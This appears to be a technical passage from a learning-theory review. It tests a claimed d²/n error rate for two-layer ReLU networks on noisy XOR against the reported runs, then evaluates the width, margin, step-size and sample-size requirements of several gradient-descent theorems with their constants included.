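To check the d²/n rate, Li and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on noisy XOR data by gradient descent, with width 128, step size 0.1 and 500 steps. In separate sets of runs, they varied the number of examples n with the dimension d fixed at 6, and varied d with n fixed at 64. They measured the error over all 2^d points and concluded that it is approximately 0.15 d²/n.

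The next table lists all their results beside this formula. The last column is the expected error of a learner that memorises its training examples and guesses on all other inputs, if the examples are independent draws.

| d | n | d²/n | Test error | 0.15 d²/n | Memorising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 3.60 | 0.4625 | 0.540 | 0.427 |
| 6 | 12 | 3.00 | 0.4500 | 0.450 | 0.414 |
| 6 | 14 | 2.57 | 0.3625 | 0.386 | 0.401 |
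| 6 | 16 | 2.25 | 0.3438 | 0.338 | 0.389 |
| 6 | 18 | 2.00 | 0.3219 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.80 | 0.3063 | 0.270 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 24 | 1.50 | 0.2469 | 0.225 | 0.343 |
| 6 | 28 | 1.29 | 0.2062 | 0.193 | 0.322 |
| 7 | 64 | 0.77 | 0.0125 | 0.115 | 0.303 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.00 | 0.1313 | 0.150 | 0.389 |
| 9 | 64 | 1.27 | 0.2484 | 0.190 | 0.441 |
| 10 | 64 | 1.56 | 0.3080 | 0.234 | 0.470 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.89 | 0.3365 | 0.284 | 0.485 |
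| 12 | 64 | 2.25 | 0.4190 | 0.338 | 0.492 |

The formula is within 17% of every measured error at d = 6 but fits the other runs poorly. At d = 7 it gives nine times the measured error, and from d = 9 on the measured error is 19% to 31% above it. The best-fit line through the d = 6 results has a slope of 0.11, compared with 0.26 for the n = 64 results. Two runs have the same d²/n, 2.25, but errors of 0.34 and 0.42.

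Only the runs with n = 64 can test the power of d, since d²/n and d/n both fall like 1/n when d is fixed. These runs do not give a consistent power. The error grows like d^1.8 between d = 9 and d = 12, but like d^6.5 between d = 7 and d = 12. The very low error at d = 7 is compatible with the theorem, which gives an upper bound, but not with error proportional to that bound.

The problems are also small. For d = 6 there are 64 distinct points, so the training set covers a substantial part of the test set. The memorising learner's error falls by 0.105 between n = 10 and n = 28, about 40% of the drop that Li and colleagues measured. With 10 or 12 examples, the network does worse than this learner. Nine of the fourteen errors are above 0.3, and an error rate cannot keep growing in proportion to d²/n as it approaches 0.5, the rate for guessing.

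The width of 128 is also far below what the theorem requires. At d = 6, Ji and Telgarsky's separator has a margin γ of about 1/22, so d/γ^8 is about 3 × 10^11 before constants and logarithms. The test errors alone do not show whether such a narrow network stayed in the linearised regime, where about d^2 examples are necessary, or turned its weights towards the relevant coordinates.

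## What a table of exponents leaves out

Most of the comparisons so far set the constants to 1. Restoring them changes the required widths by factors of millions and sometimes changes which analysis allows the narrower network.

### Constants and margins

Ji and Telgarsky give explicit constants for gradient descent, so we can evaluate their width threshold, 4096 λ²/γ^6. For n = 10^6 examples, a training loss of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it comes to

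6.2 million / γ^8.

With a million examples, the theorem requires at least 1.6 billion hidden units even for the easiest data, where the margin γ is 1/2, the largest a ReLU network can have. At γ = 0.1, it requires 6 × 10^14.

If we set the constants to 1 and leave out the margin, the same theorem appears to require 22 units. The numerical constants multiply that width by 280,000, and the margin multiplies it by at least another 256. The width does grow slowly in 1/ε, however. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 at γ = 1/2 only raises it from 1.6 billion to 3.4 billion.

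A million examples are also too few for a useful bound on the test error. At γ = 1/2, the three terms of the bound (training loss, Rademacher complexity and sampling variation) are 0.20, 0.62 and 0.01. They sum to 0.83, which is worse than guessing. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires 92 million examples, a training loss of about 0.003 and 3.2 billion units. At γ = 0.1, the same bound requires 64 billion examples and 1.4 × 10^15 units.

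The next table evaluates several training theorems, again for n = 10^6 and δ = 0.05.

| Training theorem | Width at γ = 1/2 | Width at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues, ReLU | 7 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^21 |
| Ji and Telgarsky, ReLU | 1.6 billion | 6 × 10^14 |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis, softplus | 20 million | 13 billion |
| Nitanda and colleagues, tanh, β = 1/2 | 7.5 million | 4.7 billion |
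| Nitanda and colleagues, tanh, β = 0 | 2,700 | 69,000 |
| Munteanu and colleagues, ReLU | 1,120 | 28,000 |

The targets differ slightly between rows. The rows for Ji and Telgarsky and for Munteanu and colleagues are for a training loss of 0.1, and those for Nitanda and colleagues are for a training error of 10%. The other two rows assume T = n steps, which gives a lower loss. The softplus row uses the width condition as Lei and colleagues restate it, with an initial output of at most 1.

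The theorems by Lei and colleagues and by Ji and Telgarsky both require widths that scale as γ^-8, but at γ = 1/2 those widths differ by a factor of more than four million, mostly because of the factor (ln T)^8.

Munteanu and colleagues' analysis requires about a millionth of the width that Ji and Telgarsky's does for the same data and activation, but it uses initial weights about 2 × 10^12 times larger at γ = 1/2.

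The margin can be small even when the problem is trivial. Suppose inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d = 784 dimensions and every label is +1. Two hidden units with weights w and −w and positive output signs classify almost every input correctly, because their outputs sum to |w · x|, which is positive for almost every x. By symmetry, the best separator on the tangent features is v(w) = w/‖w‖, which Munteanu and colleagues use in an example with constant labels. Its margin is about 0.4/√d, or 0.014. At that margin, Ji and Telgarsky's width threshold is about 4 × 10^21 units.

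### Which bound is smaller at a given error

The comparison table leaves out the powers of the margin, and including them can make a polynomial width smaller than a polylogarithmic one. At β = 0, Nitanda and colleagues require γ^-2 ε^-1 units, compared with γ^-8 for Ji and Telgarsky. If we treat the two margins as equal and drop constants and logarithms, the polynomial width is smaller whenever ε exceeds γ^6. This threshold is 1.6% for γ = 1/2 and one in a million for γ = 0.1. At β = 1/2, the scale that Ji and Telgarsky use, the threshold is γ², which is 25% and 1% for the same margins.

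The constants move the crossover further. For tanh units and the largest allowed step size, the training theorem by Nitanda and colleagues requires a width of about 69/(γ²ε) at β = 0 and 4,700/(γ⁴ε²) at β = 1/2. With γ = 1/2 and n = 10^6, Ji and Telgarsky's bound is smaller than this polynomial bound only at training errors below 0.5% for β = 1/2 and below 2.5 × 10^-8 for β = 0, which is lower than any error rate we are likely to care about.

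This comparison ignores that the margins are defined for different activations, so they can differ greatly even on the same data, as they do on noisy XOR.

The required width can also depend on the curvature of the activation. The function log(1 + e^(cz))/c is a smooth approximation of the ReLU that improves as c grows, so its margin approaches the ReLU margin. But the bound K₂ on its second derivative is c/4, and the width required in Nitanda and colleagues' theorem grows at least in proportion to K₂. Letting c go to infinity therefore makes the required width infinite and does not give a theorem about ReLU networks.

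The widths also apply only to training. For new data, the required sample size, up to logarithmic factors, is d γ^-2 ε^-4 for Nitanda and colleagues and γ^-4 ε^-2 for Ji and Telgarsky. With γ = 1/2, ε = 0.1 and d = 784, these powers give 31 million and 1,600 examples, so the ranking by sample size is the opposite of the ranking by width.

### Step size and total computation

A step count means little without the step size. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem requires T = 2λ²/(ηε) steps, where η is the step size. For γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.1, this is 121,000 steps at η = 1 and 12.1 million at η = 0.01, but the product ηT is the same in both cases.

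Nitanda and colleagues' proof likewise limits training time by limiting ηT. Their width of 69/(γ²ε) for tanh units at β = 0 assumes the largest allowed step. With very small steps, and correspondingly more of them, the same theorem allows a width of about 24/(γ²ε), as long as the features still separate the data at the start.

Even the step size η is not comparable between papers that scale the network differently. A step on a single example changes the output on that example by about η‖∇f‖² times −ℓ′, so we can use h = η‖∇f‖² as a common measure of step size and hT as a measure of training time. The table below applies this to the 2020 comparison and adds Ji and Telgarsky's SGD theorem. "Gradients" means the number of steps times the number of examples in each step. Since the computation per gradient is proportional to the width, the last column multiplies the number of gradients by the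 width. All entries omit the margin and logarithms.

| Analysis | Steps T | h | hT | Gradients | Gradients × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, SGD | ε^-2 | ε | ε^-1 | ε^-2 | ε^-12 |
| Cao and Gu, gradient descent | ε^-2 | 1 | ε^-2 | ε^-6 | ε^-20 |
| Cao and Gu, SGD | ε^-2 | ε | ε^-1 | ε^-2 | ε^-16 |
| Nitanda and colleagues, narrower, β = 0 | ε^-2 | 1 | ε^-2 | ε^-6 | ε^-7 |
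| Nitanda and colleagues, fewer examples | ε^-1 | 1 | ε^-1 | ε^-3 | ε^(-9/2) |
| Chen and colleagues, gradient descent | ε^-1 | 1 | ε^-1 | ε^-3 | polylog × ε^-3 |
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | ε^-1 | 1 | ε^-1 | ε^-3 | polylog × ε^-3 |
| Ji and Telgarsky, SGD | ε^-1 | 1 | ε^-1 | ε^-1 | polylog × ε^-1 |

SGD takes ε^-2 steps in the results of Cao and Gu and of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, but each step is smaller by a factor of ε than in Ji and Telgarsky's gradient descent. The training time, meaning the number of steps times the step size, is therefore ε^-1 in all three. Cao and Gu's SGD also computes fewer per-example gradients than Ji and Telgarsky's gradient descent, although it takes more steps.

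The bounds for gradient descent and SGD differ greatly once constants are included. For a test error of 10% with γ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, Ji and Telgarsky's theorem for gradient descent requires 142 million examples and 1.2 million steps, or 1.6 × 10^14 gradients, if we choose the training loss that minimises the total number of gradients. Their SGD theorem requires about 1.4 million gradients, one for each example. Both figures are upper bounds, so the difference in actual training may be much smaller.

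Recent work on larger step sizes, mostly for logistic regression (a linear model trained on the logistic loss), raises further doubt about the number of gradient steps required. Classical theory for logistic regression requires a step size η < 8 when inputs have length at most 1, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, compare results for much larger step sizes on linearly separable data, where the loss oscillates at first and later decreases steadily.

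| Step size η | Steps T | ηT |
|---|---|---|
| constant below 8 | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| 1/√ε | 1/(γ²√ε) | 1/(γ²ε) |
| 1/(γnε), two-dimensional data | n/γ | 1/(γ²ε) |
| 1/ε | (ln(1/ε))^p | (ln(1/ε))^p/ε |

The table leaves out constants, and the first and last rows also leave out factors that depend on n and γ. The third row assumes that n is large compared with 1/γ. The number of steps T ranges from 1/ε to a number that doesn't depend on ε, but ηT is always 1/ε up to logarithms. Once the oscillations end, the loss falls like 1/(ηt), so reaching a given loss takes fewer steps when the step size η is larger.

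The last row, Gong and Li's own result, shows how misleading "polylogarithmic" can be. The exponent p depends on the margin and the rank of the data. For γ = 1/2 and rank 4 or more, their formula gives p = 17. Even ignoring the bound's large constant, (ln(1/ε))^17 is smaller than 1/√ε only for ε below about 10^-76. Gong and Li acknowledge that their bounds are not tight.

Zhang and co-authors show that if the step size adapts to the current loss, about 1/γ² steps are enough for any ε, and no method that uses only full-batch gradients can do better in the worst case. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, note that Cai and co-authors have shown that large steps also accelerate gradient descent on two-layer networks. The ε^-1 step count in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem may therefore come from its restriction to step sizes η ≤ 1.

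Large steps can prevent gradient descent from converging when no linear classifier separates the data. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) cites counterexamples by Meng and co-authors.

Large steps can also lead to a different solution. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) uses the function e^(−x) y² as a simple example. Each step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x) and increases x by ηe^(−x)y². If we start at x = 0 and y = 0.1 with η = 10, y grows quickly, which pushes x up until the function is almost flat. After two steps, x ≈ 33, y ≈ 32 and the loss is 6 × 10^-12. With η = 0.1, reaching the same loss takes 48 steps, and both x and y end up close to zero.

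For logistic regression on symmetric data, Tarmoun and colleagues prove that gradient descent eventually approaches the direction with the largest margin. After any finite number of large steps, however, the weights can still have a component outside that direction, so two runs with the same training loss can end with different classifiers.

### What each theorem guarantees

The theorems also differ in what they guarantee. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Two-layer ReLU and Leaky ReLU Networks* (Kou, Chen and Gu, 2023) gives a guarantee about the training loss of the final network when the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Most of the other theorems concern performance on new data.

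| Analysis | Bounded quantity | Network | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitanda and colleagues | test error | best during training | high probability |
| Ji and Telgarsky, gradient descent | test error | lowest training loss | high probability |
| Ji and Telgarsky, SGD | test error | average over steps | high probability |
| Lei and colleagues | test loss | average over steps | high probability |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | test loss | last | expectation |
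| Kou and colleagues | training loss | last | high probability |

The guarantees for the test loss are stronger than those for the test error, since a small loss implies a small error but not the reverse.

A small average loss over training does not guarantee a small loss at the last step. If the average over 1,000 steps is 0.01, the last loss could be 10. When the loss falls steadily, the average is larger than the final loss and therefore harder to make small. For a loss of 1/t, the average over a million steps is 14 times the final value, so a theorem about the average can give a bound that is worse by a logarithmic factor than one about the last step.

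A guarantee for the best network is useful only if the learner can find that network. In their theorem for gradient descent, Ji and Telgarsky select it by its training loss, which the learner can compute. Nitanda and colleagues state their guarantee for the smallest test error during training, but their proof also covers the network with the lowest surrogate error on the training set.

Raising the probability that a bound holds usually increases its requirements only slightly. With δ = 0.05, Ji and Telgarsky's test error bound holds with probability 80%, since their proof allows a failure probability of 4δ. Raising that probability to 95% increases the required width by about 5%.

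A bound on the expected error is weaker than a high-probability bound, but a learner can reach high confidence with fewer examples by training several times than by applying Markov's inequality to a single run. Suppose the bound falls like 1/n and equals the target error at N examples. With 2N examples, by Markov's inequality, a run's error exceeds the target with probability at most 1/2. The probability that seven runs on separate samples all exceed it is at most 1/128. Reaching 99% confidence this way takes 14N examples plus a validation set to choose among the runs, compared with 100N for a single run.

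### Sufficient conditions and lower bounds

All the widths above are sufficient conditions, so a smaller exponent shows that someone found a better proof, but not necessarily that the network or its activation is better. For instance, the γ^-4 bound for smooth activations is smaller than the γ^-8 bound for ReLU networks, but Munteanu and colleagues get γ^-2 with ReLU units.

A proof that uses more information about the data can also give a much smaller width. For n inputs at right angles to each other, the margin γ is at most 1/√(2n), whatever the labels are. Ji and Telgarsky's width is then at least 16n⁴ before constants, or 1.6 × 10^13 for n = 1,000. Kou and colleagues cover the same inputs with a width of C ln(n/δ), where C is an unspecified constant and the logarithm is about 10 for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

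Examples at right angles hardly interfere with each other, because the gradient from example i moves a hidden unit along x_i, which does not change the unit's activation on the other examples. Training therefore mainly needs every example to activate enough units with the correct output sign at the start, and a logarithmic number of random units ensures this. Kou and colleagues also use small initial weights and β = 1.

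Upper bounds are informative when a lower bound matches them. The best example is sample size, where order 1/(γ²ε) is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Kou and colleagues also show that, with a fixed step size, the training loss after t steps is of exact order 1/t, so reaching a loss of ε in their setting requires order 1/ε steps.

A large gap remains between the upper and lower bounds on width. Munteanu and colleagues give an example with n points on a circle and alternating labels. Evaluating their sum for the margin gives γ = 1/(n cos(π/n)), or about 0.01 for n = 100. Their lower bound then requires at least 15 hidden units to classify all 100 points correctly. With δ = 0.05, the upper bounds are as follows.

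| Result for 100 alternating points | Width |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any training method | 15 |
| Munteanu and colleagues, two-dimensional inputs | 370,000 |
| Munteanu and colleagues, general theorem | 1.3 million |
| Ji and Telgarsky | 7 × 10^22 |

The two-dimensional bound has the same power of 1/γ as the lower bound, so its exponent cannot be improved. The widths given by the two bounds still differ by a factor of about 25,000 because of constants and a logarithm.

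A lower bound of this kind also applies only to the hardest data with a given margin. If the data are linearly separable, two units can represent a perfect classifier at any margin, because max(0, u · x) − max(0, −u · x) = u · x. So the margin alone does not determine how wide a network has to be.

### Estimating the margin of real data

To apply any of these bounds to a real data set, we need its margin. Another example by Munteanu and colleagues shows that if two inputs with different labels have a positive inner product and are a distance b apart, then γ is at most b/2. For two images with different labels and a cosine similarity of 0.95, b is 0.32 and γ is at most 0.16. With n = 10^6, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, this pair alone raises Ji and Telgarsky's threshold to at least 1.6 × 10^13 units.

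For a fuller estimate, we can compute the kernel margin γ₁ of the training set by solving a quadratic programme, as for a support vector machine. But this only places γ between γ₁² and γ₁, which may not be precise enough for a bound that involves the eighth power of γ. If γ₁ is 0.1, γ could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, and the corresponding thresholds range from 6 × 10^22 down to 6 × 10^14. We can narrow this range by drawing random initial weights and maximising the smallest margin over separators that move each unit by at most 1/√m. This problem is convex but has md variables.

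The margin on a training set is only an upper bound on the margin for the whole distribution, because further examples can lower the margin but never raise it. The general lower bound, θ/(100n³), is too small to be useful in practice. Even with θ = 0.3 and only 100 support vectors in place of the n examples, it is 3 × 10^-9.

Another informative experiment would measure how the smallest width at which training succeeds changes with the margin. If the margin falls by a factor of four, a width proportional to γ^-8 grows 65,536-fold and one proportional to γ^-2 grows 16-fold. Even a fairly rough experiment could distinguish these, provided it kept the initial weights, step size and success criterion the same throughout.
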